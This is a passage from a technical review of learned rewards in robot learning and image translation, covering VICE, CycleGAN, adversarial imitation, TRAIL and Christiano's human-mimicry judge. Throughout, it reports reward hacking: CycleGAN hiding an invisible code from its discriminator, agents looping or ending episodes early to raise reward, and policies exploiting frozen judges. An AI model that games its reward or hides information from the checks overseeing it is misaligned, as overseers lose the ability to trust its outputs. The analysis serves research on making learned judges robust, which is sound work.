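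The maze result is weak evidence because the runs varied by more than the gap between the two methods. The ant and pusher results are much clearer, because VICE solved both tasks and the frozen classifier solved neither. On these tasks, VICE also did better than training on the true success signal. That signal gives a robot no guidance until it happens to reach the goal, while the discriminator's score can rise as the robot gets closer.

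For the pushing task, Fu and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand as an upper reference:

−0.2 × (distance from arm to cylinder) − (distance from cylinder to goal).

VICE performed about as well as this hand-written reward, which needs the cylinder's exact position. A simulator can supply that position, but a robot in the real world usually can't observe it directly.

In this experiment, VICE may have helped in two ways, and final distance alone can't show how much each contributed. Its discriminator removed loopholes. It also trained on far more relevant failures than a random policy provides, which may have given the robot better guidance even where there was no loophole.

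### Adding a few human answers

Singh and colleagues applied the method to a real robot arm and addressed the mislabelled successes. At fixed intervals, their system showed a person one image from the robot's recent experience and asked whether the task was complete. If the person said yes, the system added the image to the success examples; otherwise, the image kept the failure label VICE had already given it.

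Of the images collected since its last question, the system always asked about the one the classifier rated most likely to show success. If that image showed a failure, the classifier had made the kind of mistake a policy could exploit. Singh and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, but this worked less well.

The robot received 80 success images for each of three tasks. It saw only 84 × 84 camera images and trained for about 90 minutes on the mug, four hours on the cloth and three hours on the book. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

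| Task | Human answers | Frozen classifier | Human answers without VICE | VICE alone | VICE with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The frozen classifier failed completely. VICE alone failed on the mug and was unreliable with the book, so retraining against the policy was not enough with only 80 success images. The combination worked every time, and it used far fewer answers than the 6,200 to 25,000 steps the robot took in each task.

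In simulation, Singh and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds, starting from just 10 success images per task. VICE with human answers opened a cabinet door almost every time, while VICE alone and human answers alone each failed in some runs.

The cloth task also shows how a simple hand-written reward can fail. When Singh and colleagues rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to a target position, it moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped. In the book task, a single goal image would have limited the robot to one slot. The examples showed the book in more than one slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest.

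### Robot learning in 2026

Later robotics work reused VICE. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined VICE's reward with a bonus for reaching new states. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) included VICE, hand-written rewards and ordinary classifiers in a software package for training real robots.

But retraining is still not universal. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 whenever the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85. *WoVR+* (2026) uses one classifier per task, or one per stage for a phone-packing task, and freezes them all during reinforcement learning. It also keeps giving the reward after a classifier detects success, so a single false detection can affect the rest of a run.

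Other researchers have tried to make a frozen judge good enough for many tasks. Their results suggest that this is difficult:

- *RoboReward* (2026) found serious errors in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and only 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot opened a drawer successfully.
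- *Robometer* (2026) reported that RoboReward's own model often gave full marks when the robot handled the wrong object.
- Robometer's model then showed the same kind of error in the drawer experiments.

The current method most similar to VICE with human answers comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*. Their reward model estimates the probability that a run will eventually succeed, and they periodically retrain it on the policy's latest runs. In real-world conditions unlike those in training, retraining improved success rates by 15–20% over the same model held fixed. Unlike VICE, the method doesn't label successes as failures, because it uses a record of whether each run succeeded, which a person or an automated system has to supply.

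Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) kept the fully adversarial approach in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. Their robot learned from recordings of the task, without success labels or a record of the demonstrator's actions. In under 40 minutes, it learned to pick up an object and place it elsewhere with 82% success. Behavioural cloning reached 12% and a leading reinforcement learning method 0%, although both had more supervision.

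The adversarial reward is only part of the reason for this. Han and colleagues' robot also learned to predict the effects of its actions and used those predictions to plan. A version without prediction and planning, equivalent to Kostrikov and colleagues' method, learned to reach for objects but never completed a real-world task. Performance could also fall as training continued. On a block-pushing task, the average success rate was 100% at the best point in training and 62% at the end, and a person had to pick the best version afterwards.

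A known exploit can also be fixed without retraining the judge. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues took the simulator's state after each run, moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their starting positions, and had Robometer score new images of the scene. The upper drawer, which was partly open at the start, appeared in that position however far the robot had pulled it. On the starting policy's runs, this cut the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. This repair requires a simulator during training and a designer who already knows what the robot is doing wrong. Retraining is attractive because it can lower the score of a trick that nobody has identified.

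### The same idea in alignment theory

A few years before VICE, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar way to train AI systems on tasks that nobody can score with a formula. His Arbital post *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game in which a trusted human and an AI agent both attempt a task. A judge, which is also a learning system, receives their outputs and predicts which came from the human. The agent earns a reward when the judge is wrong.

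The argument that this teaches the agent to do the task has four steps:

1. The human always completes the task.
2. The judge can learn to distinguish success from failure.
3. If the agent fails at the task, the judge can therefore distinguish it from the human, and the agent loses reward.
4. So an agent that the judge can't distinguish from the human must be completing the task.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to disasters. A trusted human is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a judge that can recognise catastrophic consequences can use them as evidence that an action came from the agent. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid them. Christiano also expects carefully engineered catastrophes to be less likely because the agent is rewarded only for resembling the human, never for its effects on the world.

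An agent may be unable to do a task the way a person does. Christiano therefore asks the human to do the task in a way that the judge might attribute to the agent. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates the problem with a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the agent can't learn to collect. The judge may come to treat collecting stars as a sign that the player is human. The agent could then keep trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano's solution is for the human to find out what the judge relies on, stop collecting stars and let the judge train again. This doesn't work if the human and the agent have no behavior in common, as when the human can only walk and the agent can only crawl.

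The same post warns against training the judge only on the agent's latest strategy. The agent could switch to a second trick when the judge learns to detect the first, then return to the first once the judge is trained only on the second, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely. Christiano recommends training the judge against every strategy the agent has used so far. The original VICE took its examples of failure from the current policy alone. Singh and colleagues took theirs from a store of the robot's past experience, mainly because real robots are too slow to collect fresh data for every update. This also keeps old tricks in the discriminator's training set.

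Christiano's argument depends mostly on its second step, which may not hold even when the judge is very capable. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs only one picture to copy from, while the judge might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to detect the copying. If it can't, further training against the agent won't help. The robot with the mug is an easier case, because an arm in front of the coaster looks different from a finished task. But if a trick produced the same camera image as a real success, the discriminator would have to give both the same score, however often it was retrained.

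## The case that adversarial objectives have loopholes of their own

A trick can also fool a discriminator even when it changes the image. The best-known example comes from CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style into another. After training on aerial photographs and street maps, it produced convincing maps, but each map also contained a pattern, too faint to see, from which the system could rebuild the photograph almost exactly. This happened even though CycleGAN's discriminators were trained throughout. Imitation learning has a different loophole, in the formula that converts a discriminator's output into a reward, and even the best possible discriminator does not close it.

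### Translating photographs into maps without matched pairs

CycleGAN's networks output pixels directly, as Goodfellow's generator does, and learn by backpropagation, without reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues still count CycleGAN's behaviour as reward hacking, because any system that maximises an objective can exploit a flaw in that objective.

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) presents the system, which is designed to work without matched examples. It receives a set of photographs and a set of maps, without information about which map belongs to which photograph. One generator, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Each generator has its own discriminator, which compares the generator's output with real images of that kind.

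The discriminators can't teach translation by themselves. If F answered every photograph with a realistic map of some other town, its maps as a group could still match the real ones perfectly. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which requires each image to survive a round trip:

L_cyc = (average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ over photographs x) + (average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖ over maps y).

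Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The term has a weight of 10 in the total loss, while each adversarial term has a weight of 1. It was meant to make F draw the right streets and buildings, because G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

### A map that leaves things out

A street map omits roof colours, trees and cars. Suppose that two photographs, x₁ and x₂, differ only in one roof, which is black in the first and white in the second. The same map y is correct for both. G can return only one photograph for y, and by the triangle inequality

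‖G(y) − x₁‖ + ‖G(y) − x₂‖ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

If F produces the same map for both roofs, G's two errors add up to at least the difference between the roofs, however good G is. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the average error is at least 127.5 per roof pixel. But if F colours the building with grey level 200 for the black roof and 201 for the white one, a difference a person would not see, G can distinguish the two cases and the error can fall to zero.

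An image has plenty of room for such a code. A 256 × 256 image with three colour values per pixel can store 24 kilobytes using one bit of each value, which is enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed that CycleGAN had learned a code of this kind. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it photographs it had not seen. One showed black dots on a white roof. F's map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G put the dots back exactly where they had been. Something similar happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and when they trained CycleGAN on other datasets.

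### How the researchers traced the pattern

When Chu and colleagues strongly increased the local contrast of the generated maps, they found fine texture in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way lacked this texture.

They then added random noise to the maps before passing them to G. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the rebuilt photograph. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, did much less harm. G was therefore getting most of its information from differences between adjacent pixels, and little from the streets and buildings a person would see.

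Chu and colleagues also tested how the code worked. They took two copies of a photograph, added a tree to a grass field at a different spot in each, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Small changes to the map thus had roughly additive effects on the photograph. But the same change added to an entirely different map did not always produce a tree, so the code also depended on its surroundings.

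Finally, they picked a photograph x* and an unrelated map, and adjusted the map's pixels by gradient descent to find

y* = the map y that minimises ‖G(y) − x*‖.

This worked from virtually any starting map. The altered map looked the same as the original, but G turned it into the chosen photograph.

The altered map is an adversarial example, an input with a tiny change calculated to make a network produce a particular output. Chu and colleagues point out that the cycle-consistency loss has almost the same form as the formula for y*, so training F to reduce that loss amounts to training it to produce adversarial examples for G. In an ordinary attack the target network stays fixed, but here training also adjusts G, and G's loss falls when it responds more strongly to the pattern. As training went on, the change needed to make G produce a chosen photograph became smaller. Dharna and colleagues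 present the case as an example of collusion.

The pattern also undermines the purpose of the cycle-consistency loss, which was to penalise wrong translations. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving video game into maps that label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. In one frame, the model labelled a car as part building and part tree but still rebuilt the car perfectly, so the mistake added nothing to the reconstruction error.

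### Where the fault lies

CycleGAN's incentive to hide a signal came from its reconstruction term, which people wrote by hand. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *StegoGAN* that when one set of images contains things with no counterpart in the other, a hidden signal is the only way to satisfy that term. On this view, CycleGAN is a plain case of reward misspecification, and its designers could have made the same mistake without a discriminator.

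Impossible demands can't be the whole explanation, though. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another, keeping the background, lighting and viewpoint the same. Each image in this task has one correct translation and no information has to be lost, but the system still relied on a faint coded pattern. Perhaps the code was easier to learn than the translation. Adding noise before reconstruction, which disrupts the code, reduced the mean squared error of the translations from 32.5 to 22.2.

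The discriminator should have been the safeguard. An ideal one would give a low score to any map with a texture that real maps lack. CycleGAN's discriminators trained alongside the generators from start to finish, and Zhu and colleagues trained them on a store of 50 earlier outputs as well as the latest ones, much as Christiano recommended for his judge. Bashkirova and colleagues suggest that the task was still too hard, because the discriminator never receives a real map and a generated map of the same place. It has to learn what is normal across all maps, and a faint texture is easy to miss among the larger differences between towns. (Discriminators can also fail in the opposite way, by reacting to differences that don't matter, which is a common problem in robot imitation.)

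Alternatively, the discriminator may have detected the pattern, at least partly, and the generator F may have achieved a lower total loss by keeping it. CycleGAN's usual code averages the reconstruction error over pixels, on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. When this error has a weight of 10, lowering the average by 0.1 reduces F's loss as much as raising the discriminator's score from 0, for an obvious fake, to 1. Chu and colleagues did not report how the discriminator scored the maps, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

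Neither term alone would have produced the hidden pattern. With only the reconstruction term, F and G could both have returned their input unchanged and got a perfect score, but anyone checking the output would have noticed the copied photograph. The discriminator ruled out visible copies, so training favoured a hidden copy that people couldn't see either. This is the most worrying part of the case for anyone who hopes that a discriminator will close loopholes.

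### Attempts to remove the hidden signal

Because the signal is so fragile, the obvious fix is to damage the image before reconstruction. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by adding noise during training. To test how much the system relied on hidden information, they replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour from the real maps' palette, which erases faint patterns, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The error on aerial photographs rose by 21.8 for ordinary CycleGAN and by 12.3 for the version trained with noise. The accuracy of the maps themselves hardly improved, from 0.233 to 0.242, while a model trained on matched pairs reached 0.301.

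They also tried a second kind of discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is fake. This lowered the rise to 7.5, with an accuracy of 0.241. However, a perfect reconstruction would fool this discriminator too, so it is not obvious why it should discourage concealment. In the same run, they also reduced the weights on the two reconstruction errors from 10 each to 1 and 2, which may account for some of the improvement.

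In face editing, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, found the effect in StarGAN, a related system. When they asked it to add eyeglasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles disappeared. When they asked it to take the eyeglasses off again, almost all of that detail came back. They tried several ways of disrupting the signal:

- Mirror flips, colour changes, and shifts and rotations did not work, because the model still found a way to conceal the information.
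- Random noise helped somewhat, but the pictures were poor and lacked fine detail.
- Requiring the model to return the original image when asked for no change led to a new problem, since it then tended to leave faces unchanged when asked for an edit.

Their own solution mostly removes the need for concealment. It passes the fine detail of the input directly to the last layers of the generator and adds a discriminator that evaluates only fine detail. This raised an image-quality score to 0.803, compared with 0.667 for noise and 0.703 for the best of the other transformations. Without the extra discriminator the score was 0.762, so the discriminator did help, though someone first had to identify which part of the image it should evaluate.

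The results for microscope images are more mixed. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to make training data for a program that finds cell nuclei. They drew masks marking where nuclei should go, and CycleGAN turned these into artificial microscope images. In one severe case, the mask contained many nuclei but the image showed only one, and CycleGAN still rebuilt the whole mask from that image almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that missing nuclei barely affect the discriminator, since a microscope image with fewer nuclei looks just as real.

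They removed the highest 50% of spatial frequencies from each image before reconstruction, then trained the nucleus finder on the generated data and tested it on real images. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct (precision) with the share of nuclei it finds (recall), rose from 68.6% to 74.0%. All of the gain came from precision, which rose from 74.3% to 94.0%, while recall fell slightly. A denoising network placed between the generators, an idea from *Reducing Steganography in Cycle-Consistency GANs* (2019), gave a similar F1 score, 74.7%. Adding noise made training unstable, and F1 averaged 50.3% and differed greatly between runs.

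Even with the filter, CycleGAN did not always draw the nuclei shown in the mask. But the filter stopped the concealment, so the rebuilt mask now matched the image, and Utz and colleagues could discard the original mask and use the rebuilt one as the label.

In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) report that the problem persists in images of kidney tissue, which laboratories stain with different chemicals to bring out different structures. They used CycleGAN to convert images of several stains into one standard stain, then ran a program that had learned to outline glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in that stain. They also tested a remedy that Chu and colleagues proposed in 2017, which gives each translated image an extra channel to store whatever the visible image can't show. The table gives the program's F1 scores.

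| Version of CycleGAN | Stains similar to the standard one | Stains unlike the standard one |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Extra channel | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| Noise before reconstruction | 0.872 | 0.709 |
| Nisar and colleagues' method | 0.856 | 0.730 |

The extra channel made results worse on the dissimilar stains, where it should have helped most because there is more information to store. Nisar and colleagues think the channel also stored features that belonged in the visible image. Their own method uses a network already trained on the standard stain, and adds a penalty that grows as the network's internal responses to translated images differ more from its responses to real ones. This method performed best on the dissimilar stains but barely improved on unmodified CycleGAN on the similar ones.

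In StegoGAN, Wu and colleagues also provide a separate path, but they add noise to disrupt the hidden one and penalise the system for sending too much through the separate path. They mainly want to stop the system from inventing features, such as tumours in a scan of a healthy brain.

All of these repairs depended on researchers knowing what the trick was. Because they knew the signal was faint and fine-grained, they could filter it out, mask it with noise or make it unnecessary. Continuing to train the original discriminators had not fixed the problem.

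### Rewards for staying alive and for stopping early

The loophole in imitation learning comes from the form of the reward, so it can exist even if the discriminator misses nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues examined two rewards with opposite faults. The reward −log(1 − D) can encourage an agent to put off finishing. The reward log D is never positive, so each extra step lowers the agent's total, and the agent can score higher by ending the episode early, even by failing.

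Suppose the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert and returns D = 0.5 at every step. The table compares an episode that ends after 10 steps, when the agent finishes the task, with one that lasts 50 steps, with no discounting.

| Reward formula | One step at D = 0.1 | One step at D = 0.5 | 10 steps at D = 0.5 | 50 steps at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.9 | 34.7 |
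| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −6.9 | −34.7 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow episode earns five times as much as the fast one under the first formula and loses five times as much under the second. The third formula, which VICE uses, gives zero reward at D = 0.5. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so D is low and the reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly learn to end the episode sooner instead of imitating the expert.

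It might seem that a discriminator would soon learn to penalise an agent that wastes time. Kostrikov and colleagues show with a small example that this isn't enough. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. The best discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two records:

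| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | Best D | Reward −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 back to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

(The paper gives the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. The conclusion is the same.) The discriminator correctly gives no reward for the backward move. But that move lets the agent repeat the first one and collect its reward again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns

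0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78,

while the loop earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44.

The loop would stop paying only if the discount factor fell below about 0.73, and researchers rarely discount that heavily.

As shown earlier, an agent's average reward per step is highest when it matches the data perfectly. The average is 0.69 for a perfect imitator and 0.62 for the looping agent. But the agent maximises the total reward over an episode, and it can influence how many steps an episode has. Retraining the discriminator doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes the best discriminator for this agent.

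### Scoring what happens after the end

Both biases arise because the usual method gives zero reward for everything after an episode ends. Designers often do this without realizing it is a choice. If the reward at every step is positive, an agent loses further reward by finishing, and if it is negative, the agent avoids further penalties by finishing.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this problem by treating a finished episode as continuing forever in one extra state, called an absorbing state. They add this state to both the expert's and the agent's records, mark it with a flag, and let the discriminator learn a score for it as for any other state. The agent then no longer gains or loses just from the length of the episode. For example, if D is 0.5 everywhere, including the extra state, and the discount factor is 0.99, every episode is worth 0.69/(1 − 0.99), or about 69, whether it ends after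 10 steps or 50.

The discriminator can now also reward finishing on time. Suppose the expert takes 10 steps, the agent takes 50, and each record includes the extra state once. That state then makes up 1/11 of the expert's record and 1/51 of the agent's. The best discriminator gives it a score of 0.82, so the agent gets more reward by reaching it sooner than by wandering through states that score 0.5.

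The reward formula alone can account for part of an agent's score. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for staying upright and moving forward. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always returned 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Good results on such tasks are therefore weaker evidence for adversarial imitation than they appear. Ho and Ermon's discriminator must still have contributed something, because their agents generally did much better than a third of the expert's score.

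The same formula hurt performance on tasks where speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People supplied 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With −log(1 − D) and no score for the extra state, the arm completely failed to learn. With a score for that state, it learned quickly, even though the demonstrations were noisy and not always efficient.

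None of these agents worked from images. The arm's discriminator received the positions and orientations of the blocks and the gripper, so the failure can't be due to poor vision. An image discriminator would introduce the same bias wherever the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends, because the bias comes from the sign of the reward and the zero reward after the episode ends.

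## Does the discriminator reward the task or incidental differences?

Supporters and critics of adversarial rewards disagree about what a discriminator learns to detect. Training only requires it to tell the robot's images from the demonstration images, and it can use any difference between them. If the robot's camera has tilted slightly since the demonstrations were recorded, the discriminator can identify the robot's images just as well by the tilt as by the robot's clumsiness, and perhaps more easily. The tilt is a spurious feature, meaning one that separates the two sets of images but has no bearing on the task.

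Spurious features can spoil a reward in two ways. If the agent can't change the feature, the discriminator rejects good and bad behaviour alike, so the reward becomes uninformative and the agent fails to learn. If the agent can change the feature, it may exploit the reward by changing the feature instead of doing the task, and so learn the wrong thing. Nearly all the clear evidence from robot imitation is of uninformative rewards.

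### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent's progress makes its discriminator worse. At first the expert lifts a block and the agent doesn't, so the discriminator can use lifting to tell their images apart. As the agent learns to lift it, this difference shrinks, and the discriminator can stay accurate only by relying more on spurious features.

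Suppose the block is in the air in 80% of the expert's frames and 20% of the agent's. Guessing "expert" when the block is up and "agent" otherwise is right 80% of the time. Once the agent lifts the block in 70% of its frames, the same rule is right 55% of the time, and at 80% it is no better than chance. If the camera is tilted differently in the two sets of frames, that difference remains as reliable a clue as it was at the start of training, however often the agent lifts the block.

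A spurious feature also shrinks the reward. With the best discriminator, the reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + p_data/p_agent), as shown earlier. If lifting and the spurious feature are independent in both sets, p_data/p_agent is the ratio for lifting multiplied by the ratio for the spurious feature. For the unskilled agent, the lifting ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 when the block is up and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 when it is down. The table shows the effect of adding a spurious mark to every frame from the agent.

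| How common the mark is in expert frames | Reward with block up | Reward with block down |
|---|---|---|
| There is no mark | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 1 frame in 100 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, lifting still earns a higher reward, but the advantage has fallen from 1.39 to 0.037, which training noise can easily hide. In the last row, nothing the agent does affects its reward. VICE's formula, log D − log(1 − D), would preserve the full advantage in the middle row. It can't help in the last row, because a network that already separates the sets perfectly has almost no loss left from which to learn about lifting.

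Żołna and colleagues suggest that this problem may be worse for robots than for image generators. A generator controls every pixel the discriminator receives, whereas a robot can't control the lighting or where objects start. This difference may be why SPIRAL++ agents could learn from discriminators that rejected all their paintings, since each stroke could still make a painting somewhat more like a photograph.

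Han and colleagues measured part of this process in a simulated block-pushing task with camera images. They compared a reward based on what the robot observed before and after each action with one based on the observation and the action. Early in training, both rewards ranked the robot's episodes roughly by their true quality. Late in training, the rank correlation with true quality was 0.27 for the observation-based reward and 0.00 for the action-based one. By then the robot moved like the demonstrator in both good and bad episodes, and only the outcome distinguished them. This confirms that a useful feature can stop being useful as the agent improves, but not that the discriminator then relies on a spurious one. The robot succeeded about as often with the action-based reward, perhaps because it had already learned the task by the time that reward became uninformative.

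### Two extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested this argument on simulated Jaco and Sawyer robot arms. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task with a hand controller. The discriminator scored single camera frames, with no information about the expert's actions, and the reward was −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score. A separate score, used only for evaluation, gave one point for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

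Their strongest ordinary baseline was adversarial imitation with randomly altered images and a rule for stopping episodes early. When the Sawyer arm had to lift a red block, this baseline scored about 165. Then they added a blue and a green block that had nothing to do with the task, and its score fell to about 30. Their own method, TRAIL, scored about 155 without the extra blocks and about 180 with them. (These are the best scores in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs.)

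The baseline's discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. The robot's episodes began with new random layouts, so an unfamiliar layout meant that the frame came from the robot. Two tests support this explanation:

- **Seeded layouts.** The researchers started the robot's training episodes from layouts taken from the demonstrations, so that the layout no longer gave the robot away. The baseline then did much better, even though its evaluation still used ordinary random layouts.
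- **Held-out demonstrations.** They recorded 25 more demonstrations and kept them out of training. The baseline's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, as if they came from the robot. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups about the same.

"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" also tested how much an agent could learn when the discriminator failed completely, by replacing it with an "oracle" that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. Agents trained this way still reached about half of TRAIL's score on plain lifting, but scored less than 5 with the extra blocks.

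An agent can learn something even when its own frames never earn a reward. This is probably because the researchers put the demonstrations into the agent's replay memory with a reward of 1 for each frame, so the agent could learn that states like the expert's were valuable. A decent score on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned the task.

The reward in these experiments was uninformative, and the robot did not exploit it. In principle, the robot could have pushed the extra blocks into one of the memorised arrangements to look more like the expert, but the researchers report no such behaviour.

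The problem also appeared without planted distractions. On four tasks that had none (lifting, stacking, stacking a banana, and inserting a block), plain adversarial imitation failed, while TRAIL performed as well as the human demonstrators. The early-stopping baseline did worse than TRAIL on all four and failed completely at insertion. In another test, where the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, the baseline got worse at lifting, while TRAIL did better than the demonstrators.

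### How TRAIL removes the shortcut

TRAIL adds two small sets of frames, called constraining sets, one from the expert and one from the agent. The designer chooses them so that only spurious features could distinguish the two. By default, these are the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the expert nor the agent has started the task by then, so a discriminator that can tell the two sets apart must be using something like the layout or the colour of the gripper.

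For expert frames E and agent frames A, let

G(E, A) = (sum of log D over E) + (sum of log(1 − D) over A).

An ordinary discriminator maximises G(E, A). With constraining sets E₀ and A₀, TRAIL's discriminator maximises

G(E, A) − c × G(E₀, A₀),

where c is 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the constraining frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. While it can separate the opening frames, the minus sign reverses its usual training on them, and it unlearns whatever it was using. The switch matters because a discriminator that was reliably wrong about the opening frames would still be detecting the spurious feature. Below 50% accuracy, the extra term disappears.

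The constraining frames can also come from a random policy run in both the expert's setup and the agent's, since its movements contain no information about the task. In a test with both a changed gripper and extra blocks, these frames worked about as well as early frames. But this approach requires new data and continued access to the expert's setup.

The method also uses early stopping, because a successful agent fills its data with frames like the expert's, leaving only spurious differences for the discriminator to use. The researchers restart an episode once the current score has exceeded the episode's median score for ten steps in a row, so finished tasks remain common in the expert's frames and rare in the agent's. Stopping according to the true task reward worked better still, but imitation is supposed to do without that reward. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could also work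 very well, but the right number differed from task to task.

### Why general-purpose fixes fell short

Data augmentation means altering training images at random so that a network can't memorise them. Żołna and colleagues varied brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added noise. The table shows how much augmentation affected the results.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
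|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Early-stopping baseline | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Early-stopping baseline | 30 | 5 |
| Lift with extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

On the harder task, TRAIL also failed without augmentation. Augmentation alone was not enough, because none of these changes hides how the blocks are arranged. A change that did would probably also hide the red block, which the discriminator has to locate to reward lifting.

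Spectral normalisation, which had helped the painting agents, did slightly better than plain adversarial imitation but still failed with the extra blocks. It restrains the score for every feature, relevant or not. Stronger regularisation of this kind can even make the discriminator favour a spurious feature if that feature is easier to detect than the relevant one.

In TRAIL, the designer supplies the missing information about which features matter by choosing the constraining sets. This requires knowing that the opening frames contain nothing relevant to the task. The researchers conclude that their method needs no knowledge of the possible spurious features, which is true in the sense that nobody has to list them. When the researchers used more than about 20 opening frames, performance gradually fell, presumably because the later frames had begun to show the task.

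The assumption also limits what the repair can fix. If people move the arm more jerkily than the robot does, frames from before any movement won't show the difference. And if a finished task looks like its starting state, as when a robot must return a tool to its original place, TRAIL would train the discriminator to ignore the frames that show success. Other fixes depend on similar knowledge. Mellor and colleagues built their complement discriminator because they knew that matching pixels was a poor guide, and a designer who adds low-quality real videos to the negative examples has already decided that looking real is not enough.

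### Looking for features that hold across settings

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, try to use variety in the data to separate the task from incidental differences. Suppose several people record demonstrations in different rooms. The movements that accomplish the task should identify an expert in every room, while wall colour may identify one in some rooms and mislead in others. Their method penalises the discriminator for using features whose predictive value changes between settings.

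To do this, they multiply the discriminator's output by a number w and ask whether a slightly different w would reduce the loss in each setting. If L_e(w) is the loss in setting e, the discriminator minimises the sum over settings of

L_e(1) + λ × (slope of L_e at w = 1)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A zero slope in every setting means that no setting would benefit from making the discriminator more or less confident. A feature that works in one room and misleads in another usually leaves a slope in at least one of them.

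They first tested this on a point moving to a goal in two dimensions, with ten expert paths that passed through different intermediate goals. The penalised version did better than the unpenalised one in 16 of 32 comparisons, which covered two imitation methods, four penalty strengths and four training schedules. These published results don't support the consistent benefit they report.

The results for simulated walking robots are stronger. The penalty raised the average score in all 16 comparisons, although scores often varied widely. In one comparison, a four-legged robot's score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. However, these robots learned from numerical states rather than images, which Ovinnikov and Buhmann leave to future work. They also did not add a known spurious feature to the walking tasks, so higher scores alone don't prove that the penalty removed one. It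 is also unclear from the scores whether the unpenalised rewards were uninformative or exploited.

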